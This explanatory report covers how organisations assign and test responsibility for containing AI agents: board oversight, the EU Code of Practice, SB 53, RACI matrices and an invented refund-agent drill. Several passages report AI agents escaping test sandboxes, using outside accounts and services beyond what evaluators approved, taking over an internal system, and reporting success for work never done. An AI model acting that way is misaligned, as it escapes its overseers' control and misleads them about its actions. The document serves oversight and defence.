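Anthropic's experience shows how easily a company can overlook a rented environment. Before its models got into real organisations' systems, it had been using its models to look for weaknesses in its internal sandboxes, but it admits that this work did not cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had also relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

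The internal owner can't inspect everything on a supplier's computers, but she can test the sandbox with a harmless script that tries to reach a website the retailer controls and to open a dummy customer record. She should run the script before the agent starts work and again while the agent is running, since the supplier may change something in between. The contract should permit these tests.

The scope has to cover which connections exist and what each one is for. OpenAI (2026) describes a July test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. The institute named the systems that were off limits but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. One of OpenAI's models then used real outside accounts and services in ways the institute had not approved.

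Pre-run checks need protected time. Irregular usually completes its evaluations in about 48 to 72 hours, so a check that takes a day would use between a third and half of the schedule. Under the contract, the evaluation period should begin only after the environment has passed the check. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is configured correctly, and to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for routes outside it.

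Notification times should be in hours. The AI Security Institute detected its problem on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column, argues that a supplier should also have to notify a customer when it finds a relevant fault during someone else's test. This is sensible, because Irregular traced incidents disclosed by several of its customers to a single evaluation scenario. If Google's test in May was one of those incidents, the fault went undiscovered for about two months.

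Evidence has to be collected before anyone needs it. SC Media recommends keeping a dated record of every run that lists the environment's version and network rules, the permitted targets, and the model and its safeguards. The customer should be able to ask which of its past runs used a configuration that later proved faulty. Irregular also wants companies to agree beforehand on how to share sensitive evidence such as transcripts. A small customer may be unable to negotiate these terms with a large cloud provider, but it can choose a supplier that offers them as standard or keep real customer records out of the rented sandbox.

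Raftari would divide the work among four people. A program owner at the AI developer is responsible for the whole evaluation, and an environment owner at the evaluator is responsible for the test environment. A security lead validates the containment and can stop the test. An incident lead coordinates notification, evidence preservation and repairs. The program and environment owners sign a document setting out the risks, and they test the boundary independently before the run. Small teams can combine the roles as long as the duties stay explicit.

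This would have given somebody the job of checking the connection in the Anthropic and Google cases. But Raftari doesn't specify which company the security lead works for. A lead who works for the evaluator may face the same deadline as the environment owner and have the same mistaken belief about how the environment is set up. Irregular hints at such a risk when it promises to document each test's setup more clearly "to prevent future misunderstandings" with customers. The customer should therefore supply the security lead. At the retailer, the head of platform engineering would be the security lead for a rented sandbox, and a security analyst would run the tests. The head of customer service would be the program owner, and the head of IT operations would be the incident lead.

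## What the board and independent reviewers should do

The retailer now has an owner for each control and a CTO who answers for all the controls, but these people all work for the chief executive. If she wants the refund agent to keep running through Christmas whatever the tests show, few of them will refuse her for long. The board can refuse her because it appoints her and can dismiss her.

A board can be ultimately accountable for containment without operating the controls, just as it answers for the company's accounts without keeping the books. Directors who meet four times a year can't decide in time whether to stop an agent that is paying out $1,000 a minute. Their job is to make sure capable people run the controls and to find out when those people are failing.

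The American case *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gives an idea of the legal minimum. A shareholder sued directors of Blue Bell Creameries after a listeria outbreak linked to its ice cream killed three people. He alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure for managers to report problems, although managers had received several warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court, assuming these allegations were true, let the case go ahead because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks. Directors who set up a mediocre reporting system in good faith would probably meet this duty.

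### What the board should decide itself

The board has to decide how much the company may lose, who answers for containment, and what directors hear about it.

Suppose the retailer's board decides that no single fault in the refund agent may cost more than $50,000. The CTO can turn that figure into requirements for the controls. During the day, staff would have 50 minutes to stop an agent that paid only undeserved refunds of the usual size, or about 12 minutes if every refund were for the full $200. The overnight cap of $10,000 an hour still allows a loss of $80,000 by morning, which is over the board's limit. The board can leave the CTO to choose between making sure that somebody would notice a fault within about four hours and lowering the cap to $6,000 an hour, which would make some genuine refunds wait.

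The cost of a customer record leak is harder to estimate. The CTO can't work out how much to spend from a target of zero leaks, so the board could instead limit how long a known gap in the sandbox may stay open.

The board should also approve the choice of accountable executive, since a chief executive might prefer someone who rarely disagrees. Requiring the board's consent to remove the accountable executive would protect that person if they stop a profitable agent.

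Finally, the board decides which events must be reported before its next meeting. The retailer's board could require any loss above $50,000, and any script that gets out of the sandbox, to be reported to the chair of the audit committee within a day.

### The three lines model

Large companies often organise this kind of checking with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. Some teams run an activity and manage its risks, other functions set rules and monitor those teams, and internal auditors examine both and report to the board. At the retailer, customer service, engineering and IT operations run the agent and its controls. The CISO, compliance and ethics set standards and monitor. Internal auditors report to the board's audit committee, so the CTO can't edit their findings.

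Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, proposed in 2023 that AI developers adopt the three lines of defence model. Researchers and product teams would manage the risks of what they build. Specialists in risk, law and security would support and challenge them, and internal auditors would give the board an independent view. Schuett argued that this could reveal risks that nobody is managing, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee executives. In a later paper, he argued that developers of the most advanced models need an internal audit function because the board otherwise relies on the executives it oversees for information. He based both arguments on analogies with other industries and did not test them on AI companies.

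Banks had already tried the three lines model, and the parliamentary commission that proposed the UK's Senior Managers Regime concluded in 2013 that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that banks had blurred responsibilities, and that risk and compliance staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money.

An organisation can follow the model and add reviewers without assigning an owner. At the retailer, security, compliance and internal audit could each report to the board that the sandbox test was overdue, without anyone ordering the test. The board should ask who has to fix such a finding, and by when, before it asks for another review.

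The retailer's security department also doesn't fit the model exactly. It helps run the controls by issuing the agent's credentials, and it also sets the standard for them and tests the sandbox. This overlap is common and not necessarily wrong, but internal audit has to check the credentials, because security would otherwise be checking its own work.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the most detailed published division of these responsibilities at an AI developer. Commitment 8 (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the text) covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced models. A developer that follows the arrangement in the middle column below is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. The last column gives a rough equivalent for the retailer.

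| Responsibility | Who holds it at a developer | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or a suitable independent body | The board's audit committee |
| Ownership, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run activities that create the risk, such as research or product, with managers beneath them | The CTO, with an owner for each control |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not also run those activities | The CISO |
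| Assurance that the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Internal audit |

Commitment 8 makes the people who create the risk responsible for it and assigns independent monitoring to others, which supports making a CTO the owner and adding a separate check on her. But it doesn't give the monitoring executive the power to stop anything. It also allows several executives to share ownership, so neither the head of research, whose teams use the service, nor whoever runs the company's infrastructure could end up taking responsibility for a service like the one OpenAI's agents misused.

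The Code also makes the board responsible for overseeing whether these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Another measure concerns culture, and one sign of a healthy culture is that employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. A board could run such a survey cheaply and might learn of problems that managers left out of their reports.

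Few companies need to follow any of this. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The underlying duties in the AI Act are binding on those providers, who may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code. In July 2026, ten days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company had outlined how its practices match the Code. This is OpenAI's own account, so it is little evidence of whether the practices work.

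The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month, probably on 24 August. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday. One set of requests asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

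On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, according to the Portuguese report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company that doesn't know this can't properly inform its board either.

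How far the Act applies to testing is not settled. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during tests but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If courts accept this, a sandbox failure could bring a developer under the Act.

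### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the law doesn't prescribe any, so a company could name one executive or set up several committees. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

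The provision most useful to a board requires a large developer to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director a report accuses. If somebody reported a warning like the one OpenAI's internal team had in May, it could reach directors even if every manager in between thought it unimportant.

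SB 53 does not prescribe a structure, so a developer can take one from the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, draws on both SB 53 and the Code and includes a part on defining responsibilities and providing resources for them.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois' SB 315 also addresses audits. An audit requirement can force a company to let in an outside auditor, but the board still has to make sure someone acts on the findings.

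The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers all of these layers. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to run internal controls, including controls to keep its models from hacking other systems, and to have an internal team check that they work. Each also promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and to appoint an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

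The accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, requires both the internal team and the board committee to ensure that the company fixes any problems, but it doesn't make any executive accountable for the fixes. British banks found the same weakness in the three lines of defence model. A signatory could solve this by naming an accountable executive.

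On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. The first reviews may therefore examine standards that are only days old. Directors could still use these reviews to ask who owns each control, since that question doesn't depend on the standards.

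The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" has 120 days from its announcement in October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That report may indicate whether the government wants to make the steps law.

The retailer trains no models and didn't sign the accord, so the Code, SB 53 and the accord place no duties on it. They may apply to its supplier, though. The retailer can read the supplier's published framework and ask whether the external auditor examined the service the retailer buys.

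### OpenAI's two safety committees

OpenAI already had an internal review group and a board committee before the break-in. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, assesses dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or his delegate decides whether to accept its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, her conditions confirmed that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a release.

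On paper this is a sensible arrangement, with advisers, a person who decides and directors who can overrule him. It did not prevent agents from escaping a test environment over several weeks in 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the two committees heard, so we can't tell from these events whether either did its job badly. When OpenAI describes the decisions of late June and early July, it mentions on-call staff, incident responders and the leaders of incident response, but neither committee. The committees may have known nothing, or may have known and agreed with the staff.

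The committee's best-known power, halting releases, may also have been of little use here, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A board committee that reviews only releases will miss problems that arise in testing.

It might have helped if OpenAI had required staff to tell the committee urgently whenever agents took over an internal system. That rule would have covered the takeover that responders found on 5 July, and the committee's chair would have had up to two days before the tests resumed to ask whether the agents had another way out. He might not have asked, or he might have been given a wrong answer, but one more informed person would have been involved in the decision to restart.

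OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models is evidence that somebody there can halt valuable work. But the chief executive could have ordered the pause alone, so it isn't evidence about the committees.

OpenAI's choice of outside reviewers also left a gap. It engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and suggest changes to its technology and procedures, while METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved. OpenAI is conducting its own review of how it responds to such incidents, which is reasonable, but directors also need an independent account of why managers let the tests continue. The board committee should hire the reviewer, set the scope and receive the report first, because the executives whose decisions are under review have a reason to limit what the review covers.

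Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outside evaluators can usually ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They would eventually use contracts to give an outsider the power to stop a developer's work. This is probably excessive for the retailer, because its outside tester visits for only a week each year and won't know what happens to customers when refunds stop. It would be enough to give the tester the right to call the chair of the audit committee directly.

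### When compliance and ethics should have a veto

Compliance and ethics staff should mostly advise. They know things that the head of customer service doesn't, but they suffer little from delays, so a veto over everything would make it easy for them to block useful changes. Adding more vetoes also blocks more good proposals. If three functions each wrongly refuse 10% of good proposals, independently of one another, about 27% of good proposals fail.

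Compliance needs a veto where the law leaves no choice, such as when it finds no lawful basis for marketing's plan to search old complaints. Where the law allows several options, compliance should explain them and let the business choose. If the head of customer service thinks compliance has misread the law, she can ask for an outside legal opinion, but she can't go ahead without one.

An ethics office should be able to veto new uses of an agent that could seriously harm people who have no easy way to complain or recover their losses. Suppose the retailer wants the refund agent to deny refunds to any customer another model flags as a likely fraudster. Some honest customers would lose money and never learn why. The ethics office could block the plan until customers who are denied refunds can appeal to a person. On smaller questions, such as whether the agent's messages sound too cold, the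 office need only advise.

Unlike a legal prohibition, an ethical objection is open to reasonable dispute, so somebody should be able to overrule it. At the retailer, the chief executive can do this in writing, and the board reads her reasons. This resembles the decision record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, which names whoever overrides a warning. They also want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through, which would rule out an ethics officer who reports to the head of product.

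Whoever approves a control shouldn't audit it, even if she is honest and careful. Suppose a compliance officer misses 20% of the flaws in the permissions she approves. If an independent auditor also misses 20%, only 4% of the flaws get past both. If the compliance officer audits her own approvals, she will probably repeat the reasoning that misled her. If she misses 90% of the flaws she missed before, 18% of the flaws remain. She also has a reason not to find her own mistakes. Internal auditors' professional standards address this by barring them from auditing an activity they were responsible for within the past year.

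The same goes for the CISO, who sets the retailer's standard for agents and confirms that repairs have passed their tests. Her department's sandbox tests are part of running the control. An auditor should check that the tests happened and covered the delivery service, and that somebody fixed the problems they found. A company without internal auditors can ask its finance director to check the records and pay an outside technician to repeat one test a year.

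### A one-page report for the board

The CTO sends the retailer's board one page each quarter. It names the owner of each control and gives five measures:

| Refund agent, July to September | Result | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss from a single fault | $31,000 | $50,000 |
| Slowest stop in a fault or a drill, from the start of the fault to the last wrong refund | 31 minutes | 12 minutes |
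| Age of the oldest containment test the retailer relied on during the quarter | 240 days | 90 days |
| Permissions still working after their end date | 1 | 0 |
| Decisions that someone challenged; that changed as a result; where an executive overruled the challenge | 7; 3; 1 | None |

The loss stayed within the limit only because the wrong refunds averaged the usual $50. At $200 each, the loss from the same fault would have passed $50,000 in less than 13 minutes. Directors who saw only the total loss would have concluded that the stop worked.

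The sandbox figure is the worst value reached at any point in the quarter. Security finished its overdue test about two weeks before 30 September, so a report of the position on that day would have hidden eight months of neglect.

An engineer's temporary access to supplier accounts is still active past its end date. This one permission may do no harm, but its automatic expiry failed, so the identity team has to find out whether expiry has failed for other agents too.

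The last measure, the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who think it is a better sign of control than the number of stops. They warn against treating stops as a score. The board should not set a target for challenges either, because staff could meet it by raising trivial objections. A year without any challenges would be worth asking about. The board also reads the single case in which an executive overruled an objection.

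The page lists the repair, the person responsible and a date beside each missed limit. The head of IT operations has to explain the slow stop, and the head of platform engineering has to explain the old test. Each quarter, internal audit recalculates two of the five figures from the original logs, without telling the CTO beforehand which two.

If a measure misses its limit two quarters in a row, the board should find out whether the CTO lacks money or authority, or isn't using what she has. It may need to give her a larger budget, accept a higher loss or choose another executive.

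## Writing the allocation down and testing it

The retailer's board knows from the CTO's report that the head of IT operations has to explain the slow stop. The engineers on duty, the identity team and the payments provider need the same information before a fault occurs. Companies usually record it in a responsibility matrix, a table with a row for each task and a code for each person's part in it.

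### The responsibility matrix

The common version is called RACI, which stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Smith and Erwin, in *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, give the usual definitions. Responsible people do the task, and several can share it. The accountable person answers for the result and has the authority to say yes or no. Consulted people give their views before a decision, and informed people hear about it afterwards.

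Each row must have "one, but only one" accountable entry. Smith and Erwin also suggest checking a finished chart by row and by column. If a row has nobody responsible, everyone may be waiting to approve the work or comment on it while nobody does it. If a person's column has many accountable entries, she may be answering for more than she can follow.

A chart can still go wrong. If the retailer lists both the CTO and the CISO as accountable for the stop, each may expect the other to arrange the next drill. A company might list both to avoid an argument between the two executives, but this postpones the argument until there is a fault.

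A committee in the accountable column is a harder mistake to spot, because Smith and Erwin allow a role to be a group or a whole department. "AI Governance Committee" therefore meets the rule of one entry per row, but it doesn't tell staff which person to phone at night. The company should enter the committee's chair instead.

A row is narrow enough to test if an outsider could find out whether and when somebody did the task. "Contain the refund agent" is too broad, because nobody could say whether its owner had done it this month. ISACA narrowed the charts in COBIT, its framework for governing IT, which used to assign roles for whole processes and since 2019 has assigned them for each practice within a process.

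RACI also has no code for a deputy. A head of IT operations who works 40 hours a week is at work for less than a quarter of the week, so the chart needs a column for deputies.

### The refund agent's matrix

The retailer's matrix follows the assignments it has already made for limits, stops and the sandbox.

| Task | Accountable | Deputy | Responsible | Consulted before | Informed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
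| Set the limits | Head of customer service | Her deputy | Customer service managers | Finance, compliance, CISO | CTO |
| Enforce the limits | Head of customer service | Her deputy | Payment engineers, identity team | CISO | Finance |
| Stop the agent | Head of IT operations | IT duty manager | Engineer on duty | Nobody | CTO, CISO, customer service, finance, compliance |
| Restart the agent | CTO | Director of engineering | Engineers repair, security tests | CISO, who must confirm that the repair passed | Customer service, finance |
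| Revalidate the limits | Head of customer service | Her deputy | Identity team lists permissions, security checks a sample | Compliance | CISO |
| Revalidate the stop | Head of IT operations | IT duty manager | Security plants a fault, internal audit times the response | Finance | CTO |
| Revalidate the sandbox | Head of platform engineering | Senior platform engineer | Security | Infrastructure team | CTO, customer service |
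| Retire the agent | Head of customer service | Her deputy | Identity team revokes credentials, engineers remove connections, security confirms | Finance, compliance | CTO |

Nobody is listed as "consulted" for stopping the agent because each consultation would give it more time to pay refunds. The head of customer service is accountable for both setting and enforcing the limits, using engineering time guaranteed by the CTO, so responsibility for a coding mistake is clearly hers.

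In the restart row, the retailer writes the CISO's veto into the cell, because RACI has no letter for a veto. An ordinary "consulted" entry would let the CTO restart the agent over the CISO's objection. The CTO remains accountable for the decision.

Smith and Erwin want charts to list roles, so that a chart stays valid even if every role changes hands. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person rather than a title. The retailer can satisfy both by keeping roles in the matrix and linking each one to a current name and phone number from staff records.

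Some consultants would discard RACI. McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* argues that it often makes decisions worse, because too many people get a vote or a veto and junior staff pass decisions back up to their managers. McKinsey prefers a scheme called DARE, in which only deciders vote and advisers can't delay a decision by demanding more analysis. The retailer could usefully copy the rule about advisers by giving compliance five working days to comment on a new limit. Compliance would keep its veto where the law leaves no choice.

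Switching frameworks won't make people follow the chart, though. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership describes a decision in which all 12 members of an executive team joined a contentious final meeting, ignoring their assigned roles. It lists both DARE and RACI among tools that often produce only a document.

### A four-part test for each entry

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test that can expose an empty entry. They wrote it for AI developers and others answering questions in public, but it also works for a row in a company's matrix. An adequate answer has four parts:

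- **A named decision owner**, who can explain the decision afterwards.
- **A date** when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
- **A number** that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- **A stop** that staff have used or have tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

Suppose the retailer's records contain this entry: "The AI Governance Committee oversees the safe operation of all agents and maintains a robust shutdown process." It fails every part because it names no person, date or number, and it describes a process without showing whether anyone has ever stopped an agent.

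A better entry would be: "Karen Doyle, head of IT operations, has been accountable for stopping the refund agent since 1 June. Staff last used the stop on 14 August, and it took 31 minutes against a limit of 12. Internal audit checked the time against the payment logs."

This entry passes even though the stop was far too slow, because the test is whether outsiders can check the claim. Here they can, and they can see that the control needs work. The ISACA (2026) poll suggests that few companies could report a tested stop, but the others could still pass by admitting that they have never tested one.

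The test doesn't show whether Doyle has the authority or money to make the stop faster. It also can't show where the 31 minutes went, which a drill can.

### Running an unannounced drill

Doyle has to make sure a drill happens every quarter, but she doesn't know the day in advance. Internal audit and a security analyst pick a Sunday in October at 11 a.m., when the daytime spending cap applies but the offices are nearly empty. They tell only the finance director, who can call off the drill if a real problem occurs.

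The analyst doesn't need to break the agent. She runs a script that uses the agent's credential to pay $1 refunds on dummy orders, with the money going to cards the retailer owns. Every refund is for a damage claim with no photograph, which should set off an alert. The orders cover many products so that they don't trigger the automatic stop for repeated refunds. An auditor then records the times:

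1. **Alert.** The auditor starts the clock at the first wrong refund and notes when the monitoring software pages the engineer on duty.
2. **Reaching the owner of the decision.** This step ends when somebody who has both the authority and the access to stop the agent is on the line.
3. **Decision.** That person decides whether to stop the agent. The auditor writes down the reason, because a correct guess and a correct diagnosis take the same time.
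4. **Stop.** The clock runs until the last wrong refund leaves the payment system, even if somebody pressed the button earlier.
5. **Confirmation.** Staff try another $1 refund with the revoked credential, which should fail, and watch the payment records for five minutes in case refunds were waiting in a queue.

The confirmation has to come from the payment system. The consultancy Bain recommends checking the systems an agent touched instead of relying on the agent's own report, since an agent can report success for something it never did. Finance should also use the records to count the wrong refunds. Many companies may find that count difficult. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. About 90% of the IT leaders surveyed were confident they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% thought they could gauge its effects within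 minutes.

### Two minutes to stop, 35 to find someone

The invented drill produces these results:

| Step | October drill | Expected after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong refund to alert | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Alert to reaching somebody who can stop the agent | 35 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Decision | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Technical stop | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| **Total to the last wrong refund** | **45 minutes** | **13 minutes** |
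| Confirmation | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Loss in a real fault at $1,000 a minute | $45,000 | $13,000 |

The engineer on duty answered her page after three minutes. The matrix made her responsible for stopping the agent, but only five named engineers could revoke the payment credential, and she wasn't one of them because she was covering for a colleague. Doyle's phone was off, and the alert didn't include her deputy's number. The payments provider refused to act because its list of authorised callers still named Doyle's predecessor, who had left the company. Eventually one of the five engineers called back.

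Letting the engineer on duty revoke the credential would save $32,000, compared with about $1,400 for cutting the technical stop from two minutes to 35 seconds. The identity team should give that permission to whoever is on shift instead of to named people. Each engineer can then revoke a dummy credential at the start of her shift, a one-minute test that would have exposed the problem before the drill did. Doyle should also put her deputy's number in every alert and update the provider's list whenever somebody on it leaves.

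That still leaves the stop a minute over the board's limit. Doyle could meet the limit by making the alert more sensitive, though this would cause some extra false alarms. She should then repeat the drill on a different day, because the 13 minutes are only an estimate.

Passing a few drills is weak evidence that the stop is reliable. A stop that fails one time in five still has a 41% chance of working in four drills in a row (0.8⁴). Quarterly drills are good at finding common faults, but the retailer needs the checks at each shift to catch rarer ones.

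Some harm happens too fast for people to stop. Raftari recommends comparing the shortest time in which an agent could do harm with the time people need to notice and stop it under a realistic workload. If an escaped script could copy the customer database in four minutes, even a perfect 13-minute response would come too late, so the retailer would have to block the script beforehand.

### Signs that an owner has the title and little else

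The drill exposed a missing permission, but an owner can also lack power in ways that timing a drill doesn't measure. Rosenbacke and colleagues connect this to an old finding in institutional theory that organisations can adopt a structure to look legitimate while their daily work carries on without it. Asking a few questions will usually reveal whether that has happened.

An auditor can ask the head of platform engineering, who owns the sandbox, when somebody last tested it and what the test found. It's fine if she has to look up the exact date. But if she doesn't know whether the last test came before or after the new delivery service was introduced, she isn't using the tests to run the sandbox.

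The auditor can then ask the controls' owner how much she could spend this week without anyone's approval. If she can't order a $6,000 containment test without persuading the department whose work it would delay, that department controls the testing.

An owner who has never refused a request may also be a formality, depending on how many she has seen. Suppose 5% of requests deserve a refusal. A careful owner would have a 36% chance of seeing no bad requests in her first 20, but less than a 1% chance of seeing none in her first 100. A quicker test is to plant a request she ought to reject, as Raftari proposes for reviewers. For example, internal audit could ask the head of customer service to let the refund agent read staff payroll records. If she agrees, she probably approves whatever she is sent.

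The clearest sign that the matrix is out of date is a listed owner who has left the company. Comparing the matrix with staff records each week would catch this, but the retailer also has to check copies held elsewhere, such as the payments provider's list.

None of these signs proves that the owner is at fault. If the owner has no budget, the organisation should provide one, because a new owner without a budget would be in the same position.

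### Evidence for matrices and drills

There is little direct evidence that a responsibility matrix prevents failures. Smith and Erwin's guidance and McKinsey's objections both rest on experience with clients or colleagues, not on comparisons of companies that do and don't use a matrix.

*A Field Experiment Testing Supervisory Role Clarification* (Schaubroeck, Ganster and colleagues, 1993) reports modest results from a randomised test of a related idea in the business services division of a large university. Supervisors discussed roles in detail with some staff while others waited for their discussions. The discussions appeared to reduce confusion about roles and dissatisfaction with supervisors, but they had no effect on physical symptoms, sick leave or other kinds of strain. Conflict between roles fell in both groups. This suggests that talking through a matrix can make jobs clearer, but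 the experiment didn't measure whether anybody made fewer mistakes.

Researchers have studied drills much more, especially in hospitals. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of a programme in which maternity staff rehearse emergencies together, and 37 reported improvements. In one study, the time from diagnosing a prolapsed umbilical cord to delivering the baby fell from 25 minutes to 14. That study compared 34 cases from the 1990s with 28 from the following decade, so other changes in care may explain part of the difference. The reviewers' own hospital uses the programme.

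The stronger studies are less encouraging. Papageorgiou and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 11 randomised trials of emergency training, which found with low certainty that the training may make little or no difference to survival. In a trial covering 87,204 births at 12 Scottish maternity units, the share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth rose from 1.32% to 1.59% after the training began. Papageorgiou and colleagues class this as a worse outcome, but the trial showed no clear effect once its researchers adjusted the figures.

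Faster teams therefore don't always improve patients' health, because survival depends on much besides speed. The refund agent is a simpler case because stopping it a minute sooner during a fault saves about $1,000. A drill that speeds up the stop should reduce losses more reliably than a hospital drill reduces deaths, but only if staff respond to a real fault as they did in the drill.

The hospital studies also suggest practising communication as a team. Among 19 teams handling a simulated seizure in pregnancy, the faster ones declared the emergency aloud earlier and confirmed instructions to each other more often. Members' scores on knowledge tests didn't predict which teams were faster. The sample is small and the pattern is a correlation, but it is a reason to drill the engineer, the shift leader and the payments provider together rather than send each of them on a course.

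*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) is a rare study of a real disaster. Health services in Manchester had rehearsed for mass casualties in March 2017, two months before a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Staff who had taken part in the exercises felt better prepared for the attack, and some said they had helped colleagues who hadn't taken part. Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence", but that overstates their findings. Their 86 survey responses and 21 interviews recorded how staff thought the response had gone, and they didn't measure whether more patients survived.

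The case for drills is stronger for finding faults than for training people. *Inhospital cardiac arrest* notes that earlier unannounced simulations in hospitals had uncovered missing or broken equipment. The retailer's missing permission is a similar fault, and finding it was useful whether or not the engineer learned anything. But exercises also miss things. According to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, participants in exercises across Asia, the Middle East and Africa rated them lowest for identifying key gaps.

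These studies concern hospitals and public health, so applying them to AI agents is partly guesswork, but one of their warnings carries over easily. Skryabina and colleagues note that health services keep identifying the same lessons in exercises and real emergencies, which indicates that they often don't fix the problems they find. Doyle's drill therefore needs to end with a list of fixes, each with a person responsible and a due date, and the next drill should begin by testing those fixes.
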